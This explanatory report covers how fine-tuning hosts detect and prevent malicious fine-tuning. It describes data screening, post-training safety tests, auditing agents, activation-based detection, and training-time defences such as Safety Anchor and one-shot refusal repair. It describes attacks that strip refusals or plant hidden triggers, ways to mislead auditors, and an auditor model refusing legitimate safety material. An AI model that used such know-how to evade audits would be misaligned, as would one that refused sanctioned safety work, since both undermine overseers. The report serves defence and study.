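When training ends, Microsoft tests the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. Software simulates conversations with the model and measures how much harmful content the model produces in the same four categories. If the rate is too high in any category, Microsoft blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. Microsoft doesn't charge for that training run, and the customer can revise the data or the intended use and submit the job again.

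Microsoft's tools for testing AI applications show how such a test can work. One GPT-4o model plays an adversarial user, and a second labels the answers by risk. The result is a defect rate for each risk, such as the percentage of answers that encourage violence. Microsoft doesn't say what rate it accepts from a tuned model.

OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories. Several of these aren't on Microsoft's list, such as propaganda, the exposure of sensitive data and advice on committing crimes. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many questions in any one category. OpenAI doesn't bill customers for the time the tests take.

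A customer can pause a job and use the partly trained model. Both companies test these models as well as finished ones. Microsoft also lets more of a customer's staff train models than deploy them, so the customer can check its own people's work. According to the same guide, by April 2026 Microsoft was offering selected customers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a newer model than those on its February list, in a private preview.

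Testing the model can reveal damage that nobody could have found by reading the training data. If a chatbot stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmless school lessons, a check of the data would find nothing wrong, but a test of the model might catch the problem. However, a fixed test finds only the problems its questions bring out. For example, a test that uses only harmful requests would mostly miss emergent misalignment.

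Egler and colleagues measured how well a fixed test detects malicious fine-tuning by itself. An AI system judged the tuned models using only the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' experiments. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest jobs, it caught 19.4% of the malicious ones. They deliberately chose kinds of misuse that are hard to detect, so a host would probably catch more of the crude attempts. Microsoft's page gives no detection rate for either of its checks.

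### Honest customers who were blocked

Customers' forum posts describe the problems that wrong rejections cause. Each post is one person's account, and outsiders can't inspect the data, so the posts show that these problems occur but not how often.

Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation's attempt to build a classifier on Microsoft's service, using training data that had to include violent examples. Microsoft had approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but the fine-tuning job still failed, with an error message that included "violence (70)", apparently the number of lines flagged. Ayala asked whether the approval could extend to training. Microsoft's documentation suggests that it can't, because the thresholds for fine-tuning are the same for every customer and don't depend on any filters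 the customer has set up.

This loss seems unnecessary. People who build tools to detect threats or abuse need examples of both. A host could let them train on violent text if it restricted the tuned model's output to a short list of labels, such as "threat" and "no threat", because the model then couldn't write threats itself.

OpenAI's customers have had trouble finding out what was wrong with their data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for GPT-4.1, its smaller versions and every GPT-4o model, although GPT-3.5 had trained on the same file. The public moderation model had flagged nothing in the file, even at a very sensitive setting. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a similar case and asks whether OpenAI adds up the risk across a whole file. The error message in the first case suggests that it might,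 since the reason given was "too many examples" that break the rules.

OpenAI may have good reason to keep its private screen different from its public tool. If the two were identical, a dishonest customer could keep editing a file until it passed and only then submit it. But the difference also means that an honest customer can't tell from the public tool what the private screen will reject. Microsoft names the failed category when it rejects a file, a compromise that helps both honest and dishonest customers. OpenAI's error message in the first case did not name a category.

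Some models failed the safety tests for reasons unrelated to their training data. One customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before, and the model failed. Someone replied in the thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and that customers might have to wait a day or two before trying again. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers reported that the tests had crashed. Both kinds of error delay businesses that are waiting to launch a product.

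### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a host runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs in a year, 10 of which are malicious, and its screen catches 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The screen would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 1,000 honest ones.

| | Jobs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
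| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest | 99,990 | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

The host finds nine of the ten malicious jobs, but they are mixed in with about 1,000 honest ones. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here, 0.9% of flagged jobs, or about one in 112, are misuse. A host that blocked every flagged job would wrongly block more than a hundred customers for each misuser it stopped. Having people review the flagged jobs instead, at half an hour each, would take about 500 hours.

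Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A screen that caught all ten malicious jobs would still flag the same 1,000 honest ones. For half of the flagged jobs to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. The host would need tens of thousands of honest jobs to measure a rate that low.

The calculation depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs were malicious, the same screen would catch 900 of them and flag 990 honest jobs, so nearly half of the flagged jobs would be malicious. The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally serious. A host might accept wrongly delaying a hundred chatbots to stop one model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not to stop one that writes spam.

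It is therefore better for the host to review a flagged job more closely than to end it. The review has to be practical to run on a thousand jobs and able to find things the first screen can't.

### Auditing the whole job

*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies and colleagues, 2025) showed that checking training examples or answers one at a time cannot be enough to prevent misuse. The host also needs to examine the dataset as a whole and compare the model before and after training.

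Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent to do this. The agent is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in most of their tests) with tools and an instruction to investigate one fine-tuning job. It can read individual training examples, have other models summarise the entire file, put the same question to the base model and the tuned model, run the 330 harmful instructions, and write short programs. It can use these tools in any order and any number of times. At the end, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and a written explanation. The host chooses the score at which it treats a job as malicious.

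The tools work best together. The agent reads some of the data, forms a hypothesis about what the model has learned, and writes questions to test it. A fixed test can't do this because its questions are the same for every job. The agent can also query the base model, so it can distinguish problems caused by the customer's training from those that were already there.

The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs and five honest ones, which they had run on OpenAI's service. The honest jobs included general instructions, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of malicious-job audits that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

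| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
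| Ten audits and a lead auditor, with data and questions only | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 56.2%, nearly three times the rate for the fixed test alone. The agent caught each of the eight kinds of misuse at least some of the time, and for many it could also explain what the training was meant to achieve. An explanation gives a human reviewer something to check and a wrongly accused customer something to answer, unlike a list of failed categories.

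Still, the agent missed the malicious job in over 40% of audits. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could often get past the agent and that it isn't ready for use in a real service.

The false-alarm rates are also less certain than they look. Five honest jobs audited 20 times each make 100 audits, so a rate of 1% means a single false alarm. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be 5%. In the table, letting the agent write programs seemed to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, yet it made almost no difference at 5%. One or two more high scores among the honest jobs could produce a jump that large. Five datasets also can't represent the variety of jobs a real service would receive, which might include violent court records or medical photographs.

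#### What counts as a false alarm

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. But the agent often gave the protein job a high score because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently capable agent can prompt an ordinary model into misbehaving and then report it as dangerous.

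In the experiment, any alarm about an honest job counts as an error. But a host might find some of these alarms useful, since the owner of a tuned model that has stopped refusing harmful requests would want to know. The host could use the agent's report to tell deliberate harm from accidental damage. A warning about accidental damage is not an accusation, so the host could tolerate more false alarms of that kind.

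#### Repeating the audit

Single audits of the same job often disagreed because the agent might focus on a few unrepresentative examples. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits and passed the results to a lead auditor, which could read the full records and investigate further before giving a final score. With access only to the data and the two models, this method caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

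This may be the more useful result for a host, because when misuse is rare, removing false alarms matters more than raising the detection rate by a few points. However, the test found no false alarms on only five honest jobs, so there could still be some among 100,000.

The choice of auditor model also made some difference. When the auditor could see the training data and question both the original and fine-tuned models, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, rarely flagged honest customers but was poor at drawing out harmful behaviour. The researchers avoided Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to discuss some of the material. A host that wants to use its best model as an auditor may first have to relax that model's refusals. These models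 date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might do considerably better.

#### What an audit costs

A single audit using the data and questions took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost. The agent with every tool costs more, and the version with ten audits would cost at least $10, or about 8% of the job's price.

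Those proportions depend on the size of the job. In 2023, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid its refusals and cost less than $0.20, so even the simplest audit would have cost five times as much. A host could cover the cost of the audit with a minimum charge.

In the invented example, auditing all 100,000 jobs at $1 each would cost $100,000, while customers would pay $12 million for the training. The host could also audit only the 1,009 jobs that the first screen flagged. If the agent caught 56% of the malicious ones and wrongly accused 1% of the honest ones, about five malicious jobs and ten honest ones would still be flagged, few enough for staff to study each properly. But the host would then find only five of the ten malicious jobs, while the screen alone found nine. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because an honest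 file full of violent text could easily set off both.

#### Looking inside the model

Egler and colleagues' agent saw only what the tuned model wrote. The researchers expect detection to improve if the host also examines the model's internal activity, which it can do because it has the weights. *CANARY* (2026) proposes a method for doing this. Its premise is that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are harmful, the damage doesn't show in ordinary answers but already leaves a pattern in the model's activations. The method runs a set of prompts through the network in two passes and computes a score, without generating text or needing examples labelled as harmful.

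That would be much faster than an agent's investigation, so a host could apply it to every job and every saved version of a model. But the score wouldn't tell a customer what to fix, and a host would probably still need an agent or a person to find out why it was high. Like any screen, it would be useful alone only if false alarms were extremely rare.

An attacker who knows that a host uses an auditing agent will try to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They tested it on eight kinds of misuse, all known from published research, so their results provide little evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

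### Filtering requests and answers

Once a tuned model is in use, the host can check every request and every answer. Microsoft does this in real time for both tuned and base models, and blocks content above a configured severity. Its default settings cover the four categories from the earlier checks, copyrighted material, and prompt injection, in which a user words a request to override the model's rules. For models in its wider catalogue, the default text filter blocks anything rated medium or higher.

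Fine-tuning doesn't weaken these filters. They also act on real requests, so the host no longer has to predict what a customer will do. If the insurer's model had stopped refusing harmful requests and a clerk asked it for help with a violent crime, a filter could still block the answer.

Filters have some of the same gaps as data screening. A filter built for violence and hate will let through insecure code or bad tax advice. Filtering also takes computing time and can delay answers. For example, OpenAI sometimes runs extra checks before it starts to display an answer, and shows nothing if the answer fails them.

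The right filter setting can also change from one model to the next. Microsoft warned customers that GPT-5.4 was more likely than earlier versions to produce explicit content, and recommended that they recheck their filters before launching. If two versions of a base model can differ that much, a host can't assume one setting will suit every customer's tuned model.

Some customers have permission to loosen their filters, as Ayala's organisation did. Fine-tuning may also have removed their models' original refusals, so the test before deployment may be the last automatic barrier to a harmful answer. This is a good argument for Microsoft's refusal to let these customers loosen that test as well, even though it blocked a legitimate project.

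### Reviewing an account

Microsoft uses a system that scores patterns across a customer's requests. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, and so do repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, because they suggest intent. A novelist's single violent scene should score much lower than a hundred attempts to obtain instructions for an attack.

When the system flags an account, Microsoft may sample its requests and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews them first. If its confidence is too low, or it isn't available, an authorised employee may read them. This order saves staff time and limits how much of a customer's data people read.

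Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for customers it has exempted from human review. Some advanced models have stricter conditions for this exemption. If automatic checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse on an exempt account, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

Reviewing patterns of use works best against sustained misuse, because someone who needs only one dangerous answer may get it before any pattern forms. The host also needs to know which accounts belong to the same person, and that depends on how well it checked identities at the start.

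The host could make better use of what it learned earlier in the job. A model trained to sort letters into forty categories shouldn't need to write computer code, so the host should find a request for code more suspicious there than on a general chatbot. The host might also look more closely at a model that passes the safety test if the customer's previous three failed. Microsoft records only whether each model was deployable, which would be enough to count the failures but not to see what went wrong.

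### Suspending a model or a customer

If a review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or repeated, the customer usually gets a chance to explain it or fix it. A customer that does neither may lose access to particular capabilities or to the whole service. Microsoft can also limit an account's requests to contain the damage while it and the customer work out what happened.

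Because the weights never left the host's servers, suspending an account cuts off everyone who uses the model. This helps stop criminals, but it can be harsh on a business. If Microsoft suspended the insurer's account because one clerk had misused the model, the whole company would have to go back to sorting letters by hand.

OpenAI can act against one user of a customer's product without affecting the others. The customer attaches a code, called a safety identifier, to each user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may restrict or block an identifier associated with suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests. OpenAI tells customers that they need their own controls for these blocks to be effective, presumably because a blocked person could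 otherwise return under a new identifier.

OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so one blocked by mistake stays blocked. A permanent block is reasonable only when the evidence is strong, and the base rates make it hard to get strong evidence from an automatic flag. A temporary suspension would harm a wrongly accused user much less and stop further use just as quickly. Neither a block nor a suspension can take back answers the user has already received.

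## Can models be trained so that safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Because a host runs the training, it can go beyond screening and testing and change the training procedure to protect a model's refusals while the model learns the customer's task. It can do this on every job without first identifying dishonest customers, which avoids the false alarms that screening produces.

A developer that publishes its weights can't enforce protections that work during fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why protections against harmful fine-tuning wear off, assumes that the owner of a downloaded copy controls the data, the loss, the learning rate, the number of training steps and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Such an owner can disable a protection of this kind by leaving it out of the training process, which a customer of a hosted service usually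 can't do.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) sorts protections by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. A developer that publishes its model's weights can use the first kind, because those protections are part of the weights. The other two kinds need a host to apply them.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily because the model is still able to do what it was trained to refuse. If the developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, the model has less dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to expose.

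Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, measured how much this helps. It made Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights, by training an earlier model, K3, much further. During that training, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

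Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it chose. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 had solved 33.3%. The further training would therefore have added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth.

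Moonshot's aim was modest. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the removal did some good, since it brought K3.1 Pro's score below the 85.7% that DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, got on the same test. But a model that solves four out of five of the test's tasks is still a powerful hacking tool, and anyone can download it.

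The effect was probably small because attacking software takes much the same skill as repairing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to remain able to repair software. Moonshot also describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website as a post-trained version of K3, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 had learned about security.

Biology may suit this approach better, because some of the dangerous knowledge is in data that a developer can easily identify. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA sequences instead of text, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning partly restored the missing ability. The tuned model became somewhat better at a prediction task involving a virus it had never seen, though it remained well behind a specialised tool. They tested only prediction,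 not the design of new sequences. They also point out that leaving out this data makes a model less useful for developing vaccines.

If dangerous material is removed from a model's training data, anyone who wants to restore the missing ability has to supply that material. A host that screens uploads can recognise virus genomes much more easily than subtly bad advice. Removing the material therefore protects a hosted model better than a published one with the same weights.

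### Hardening a model in advance

Before offering a model to customers, a developer can also train it to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a case in which a customer uploads data for an ordinary task, and some of the examples are harmful. The tuned model does the task well, which hides the loss of its safeguards. The host has to prepare the model without seeing the data or knowing how much of it is harmful.

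*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training so that the model learns to refuse in spite of it. After harmful fine-tuning, models of several sizes protected with PATCHER complied less often with harmful requests from three standard collections than models protected with rival methods. PATCHER also preserved the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. Training for longer on the same harmful data did not easily undo the protection.

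Still, *A Few Steps Further* finds that defences of this general kind erode as training continues. The owner of a downloaded copy can keep training for as long as they can afford to, but a host can cap the number of training steps. Defences that last for only a limited number of steps may therefore be enough on a hosted service.

### Adding a safety term to the loss

Most protections that act during fine-tuning change the quantity that training tries to reduce. In its basic form, this is

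L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λR(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights. L_task is the loss on the customer's data, which is all that ordinary fine-tuning would reduce. R measures how far the model has moved away from safe behaviour, and λ, a number the host chooses, sets how much R counts. If λ is zero, the customer gets ordinary fine-tuning.

Hosts can define R as the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals, which amounts to mixing safety examples into the customer's data. They can also use the squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² between the current weights θ and the original weights θ₀.

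Raising λ costs the customer some of what they are paying for. Imagine a model with a single weight, which starts at w₀ and would move to w* if only the customer's data counted. If the task loss is (w − w*)² and the penalty is λ(w − w₀)², training ends at

w = (w* + λw₀) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the weight moves halfway, and with λ = 9 it moves only a tenth of the way. A strong penalty keeps this model safe by limiting how much it learns. Real models have billions of weights and can often learn a task by moving them in directions that barely affect safety, so the trade-off is usually milder.

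The right balance between safety and task performance also varies from task to task, which is a problem for a host that wants one setting for everybody. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on conflicting gradients helped explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals, tried different balances on Llama-3.1-8B. The range of acceptable settings was fairly wide for training on database queries but narrow for maths. For some pairs of tasks, the ranges barely overlapped.

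#### Lisa and the limits of distance

Lisa, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines both versions of R. Training switches between the customer's data and safety examples every few steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the safe weights. Later researchers mostly use it as a baseline. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Lisa delayed the damage from harmful fine-tuning more than it prevented it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples. After five passes through the data, the model complied with 12% of harmful requests with Lisa and 95.5% without it. After twenty passes, the model with Lisa complied with 55.8%.

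Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Safety Anchor*. They trained a model on harmful examples with a strict penalty on distance from its original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance hardly changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%. A model learning a harmless task, judging whether film reviews were positive, moved more than 2 units away. Tightening a distance limit would therefore have obstructed the harmless training before it stopped the harmful training.

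#### Restricting the direction

If distance is a poor guide, a host can restrict the direction in which the weights move. Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues, compares a model's weights before and after its safety training to find the direction in which that training moved each layer. If a customer's finished adapter moves a layer too far from that direction, the method projects the adapter's change onto it. This requires no extra data, but it requires both versions of the model, which the developer always has but another company hosting the model may not.

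The method that Zhang and colleagues developed acts at every training step. In its simplest form, let g be the gradient of the task loss and s a direction of length 1 along the safety gradient. If the two conflict, so that g · s is negative, the host replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · s)s

Now g′ · s = 0, so to a first approximation the step no longer makes the model less safe. The full method protects several directions, which it can estimate from a single refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that models kept nearly all their original safety and still learned their tasks, even in long training runs.

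A cruder option is to freeze some of the weights. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tests this along with other defences on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Freezing helped when a few harmful examples accidentally got into a customer's data, but not when an attacker could choose how many to include.

### Safety Anchor

Lu and colleagues' own method leaves the weights free to move and constrains what comes out of them. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, the final hidden state h, and every possible next token t gets the score

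score(t) = h · w_t

where w_t is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that token. The higher the score, the likelier the token. To start complying with a request that it used to refuse, the model has to produce a different h.

Before a job starts, the host runs a few harmful requests, called anchors, through the original model and saves the final hidden state for each. During fine-tuning it keeps running the same requests through the changing model and penalises any difference:

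R(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖h_θ(xₖ) − h₀(xₖ)‖²

K is the number of anchors, and xₖ is the k-th anchor. h₀(xₖ) is the hidden state saved from the original model, and h_θ(xₖ) is the one the model produces now. Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and set λ to 50.

The penalty has to apply to the last layer. When it was applied two layers earlier, the tuned model still gave harmful answers to 55.9% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% at the last layer, because the layers after the penalty had learned to undo its effect. Only the fixed scoring step comes after the final hidden state, so no later layer can undo a penalty applied there.

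#### Results

In the main tests, Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B adapters for twenty passes on four tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories, solving maths problems and following general instructions. A tenth of the examples in each training set were harmful. They then sent the tuned models 1,000 new harmful requests, and a classifier labelled the answers. The task score is the average over the four tasks, using accuracy for three and win rate against a reference model for the fourth.

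| Method | What it tries to control | Harmful answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | Shifts in the model's internal activity | 62.5% | 73.3 |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.3% | 73.7 |
| Lisa | Distance from the original weights | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | The first few tokens of an answer | 25.1% | 76.0 |
| Safety Anchor | The final hidden state | 5.7% | 78.2 |

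Safety Anchor was by far the safest, and on average it did not reduce performance on the customer's tasks. DeepAlign did better on maths (88% against 82.6%) but worse on the other three tasks. The comparison may slightly favour Safety Anchor, because Lu and colleagues tried six values of λ for it but ran Lisa, Vaccine and Booster with the settings recommended by those methods' inventors.

The results held when 30% of the training data was harmful: 7.3% of Llama's answers were harmful, compared with 6.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% for Gemma-1.1-7B. They also held across fifty passes through the data, and when the harmful behaviour was meant to appear only after a hidden trigger phrase.

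Raising λ from 50 to 200 improved safety but lowered accuracy on an easy task. Harmful answers fell from 5.8% to 4.1%, while accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.15% to 92.89%, or 11 more mistakes in a test of 872 reviews. The eight anchors made training 7% longer.

Even one anchor reduced harmful answers to about 6%. Lu and colleagues think this works because harmful requests of all kinds produce similar final hidden states, so keeping one fixed also keeps nearby ones fixed. On average, new harmful requests were 2.5 units from an anchor and harmless ones were 6.8. But the harmless ones were film reviews, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. The tests did not cover questions such as a nurse asking about a fatal dose or a security engineer asking about an exploit, which may be much closer to the anchors.

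The method also can't make a model safer than the original, because it holds the model to what the original would have done, including any mistakes.

This method helps protect privacy because the host needs only the anchors and the original model, and never has to read the customer's data. The host could protect the insurer's model without anyone looking at a policyholder's letter, and could in principle do so even if training took place inside a protected area that its staff couldn't see into.

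### Repairing the tuned model

A host can also repair the model's safeguards after fine-tuning, before the customer uses the model. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group that worked on the conflicting gradients, found that one training example can be enough for this repair.

The example is a short question about getting past security checks, answered with a refusal. After the customer's job ends, the host trains the tuned model on this example for ten passes. The researchers chose it from 256 candidates by searching for one that would move the model's answers to harmful requests back towards the original model's without changing its answers on the customer's task. The choice of example made a large difference on a Llama-2 model damaged by harmful training. The model still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests after training on a refusal to write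 malware, but with 0.3% or less after training on any of three vaguer refusals that named no particular crime.

The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests at each stage. The open-weight models were given Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, and a classifier judged the answers. The task scores measure maths accuracy for the first three models and similarity to the correct database query for GPT-4.1.

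| Model | Training data | Original | After tuning | After repair | Task score before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths and 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0% | 84.7, 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths and 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 97.0% | 17.3% | 51.2, 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths and 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 96.4% | 10.0% | 80.3, 80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmless database queries | 0% | 12.4% | 0% | 100.0, 99.8 |

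The repair brought every model back to about its original level, or slightly below it, so Mistral, which began with weak safeguards, still had weak safeguards afterwards. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmful examples instead, it complied with 96.4% of requests, and the repair again reduced that to zero.

The repair was compared with seven earlier methods on Llama-2-7B, which complied with 15.4% of harmful requests after training on database queries. Lisa lowered this only to 12%. STAR-DSS, a 2025 method that adjusts training token by token, matched the repair's 0% but took 2.45 extra hours of processor time, compared with 0.02 for the repair. At 0.02 hours each, a host could repair 100,000 models of this size in about 2,000 processor hours, so it wouldn't have to decide which ones looked suspicious.

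One sentence can undo a hundred harmful examples, and in further tests it undid a thousand. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusals depending on very few directions in the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions accounted for 92% of the safety gradient's strength (the sum of its squared components). The gradient from one general refusal pointed mostly the same way as the average over many. The harmful training had pushed the model along these directions, and the repair pushed it back.

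Too strong a correction can make a model less useful. In a variant where the researchers could adjust the correction's strength, the best results came at 1.0 to 1.2 times the normal strength. Above that, the model began refusing harmless requests. Adding more refusals to the repair also lowered task scores without making the models noticeably safer.

An honest customer could do this without the host's help, since it is a second, very short fine-tuning job. The insurer, for example, could add ten refusals at the end of its own training. But to stop a dishonest customer, the host has to make the repair the last step of every job and repeat it whenever the customer resumes training.

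### How demanding the tests were

Few of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence. The PATCHER study went furthest, testing four categories of attack adapted to its defence, including changes to the training settings and the loss. Many hosts wouldn't let a customer make those changes. Lu and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and tried the hidden trigger, but designed no attack specifically to defeat the anchors. Zhang and colleagues ran one relevant test, in which the customer's data taught a harmful answer to the same question used in their repair. The repair still worked, but they left testing against more thoroughly adapted attacks for future research.

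This is a serious gap, because a host's customers could read the same papers. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks aimed at a different stage of fine-tuning and found that the defences rarely worked. They used models with only 1 to 4 billion weights, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Still, it is a good reason for a host to combine several protections.

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models might be easier to protect because they have more room to learn a task without disturbing their refusals, or harder because they have more ways around a constraint. The one-example repair has the best evidence of working on larger models. It took no longer to work on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights than on one with 7 billion, and it also worked on GPT-4.1, which customers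 could actually fine-tune.

Lu et al. and Zhang et al. tested only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the harm can come from the grader instead of the uploaded file. The anchor penalty depends only on the anchors and the weights, so a host could add it to reinforcement training too, but nobody has shown that it would preserve safeguards there.

The safety scores also measure only harmful answers to harmful requests, as *TamperBench* does. They would miss most emergent misalignment, and restoring a model's refusals might not fix it, so a host that relied on these methods would still need broader tests.

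No major host appears to have said publicly that it adds a safety term to customers' training or repairs their models afterwards. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides describe screening the data and testing the result. A host might add a safety term or repair models without announcing it, but the experiments on GPT-4.1 show no sign that OpenAI did either effectively. Training on harmless database queries weakened the model's refusals, and training on harmful examples almost eliminated them.

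The methods would suit some services better than others. Google could add an anchor penalty or a final repair to its Gemini tuning without changing anything the customer does. Tinker's customers write their own loss and decide the order of the training steps, so the host has less opportunity to intervene. They can also download the trained weights, as Crusoe's customers can, and then remove the protection with further training on their own machines.

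## Who should be allowed to fine-tune which capabilities?

Some fine-tuning jobs are useful or dangerous depending only on who asks for them. A public-health laboratory might tune a model to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, so it can update a vaccine in time. Someone planning an attack could run the same job to choose which mutations to build. Because the training data and the tuned model would be identical, a filter that checks only content has to allow both jobs or block both.

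Vetting gives the host information that isn't in the file. Bayes' rule shows how much this can help. Take the odds that an applicant is malicious, meaning the number of malicious applicants divided by the number of honest ones. Among the applicants who pass a check, the odds become

odds after = odds before × (share of malicious applicants who pass ÷ share of honest applicants who pass)

If malicious and honest customers upload the same file, a content filter passes both groups equally often, so the malicious share of approved customers stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 customers ask to tune a model on virus data and 10 of them are malicious. If a check of identity and purpose passes 10% of the malicious customers and 95% of the honest ones, it approves one malicious customer and about 9,490 honest ones. The malicious share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in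 9,500. The host also turns away about 500 honest customers, and who they are matters a great deal.

Knowing a customer's identity also helps deter misuse after approval. Chan and colleagues argued that states struggle to deter attackers because they often can't identify them. A customer who has shown the host a passport is easier to find, and so has more reason not to misuse the model.

### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

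*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how such vetting could work. Sarah Carter, a science-policy consultant, and Greg Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, where Butchello is on staff. More than 30 experts contributed through interviews, a workshop in September 2025 and comments on drafts. The framework covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Most of these tools are much more specialised than a chatbot.

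Carter and Butchello sort these tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm, for example by designing a more dangerous virus. Three things can raise a tool's level: new laboratory data in its training or testing, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. The checks on a user depend on the tool's level and on whether the user receives the full model (its code, training data and weights) or only uses it through an API.

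| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes from many forms of life, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
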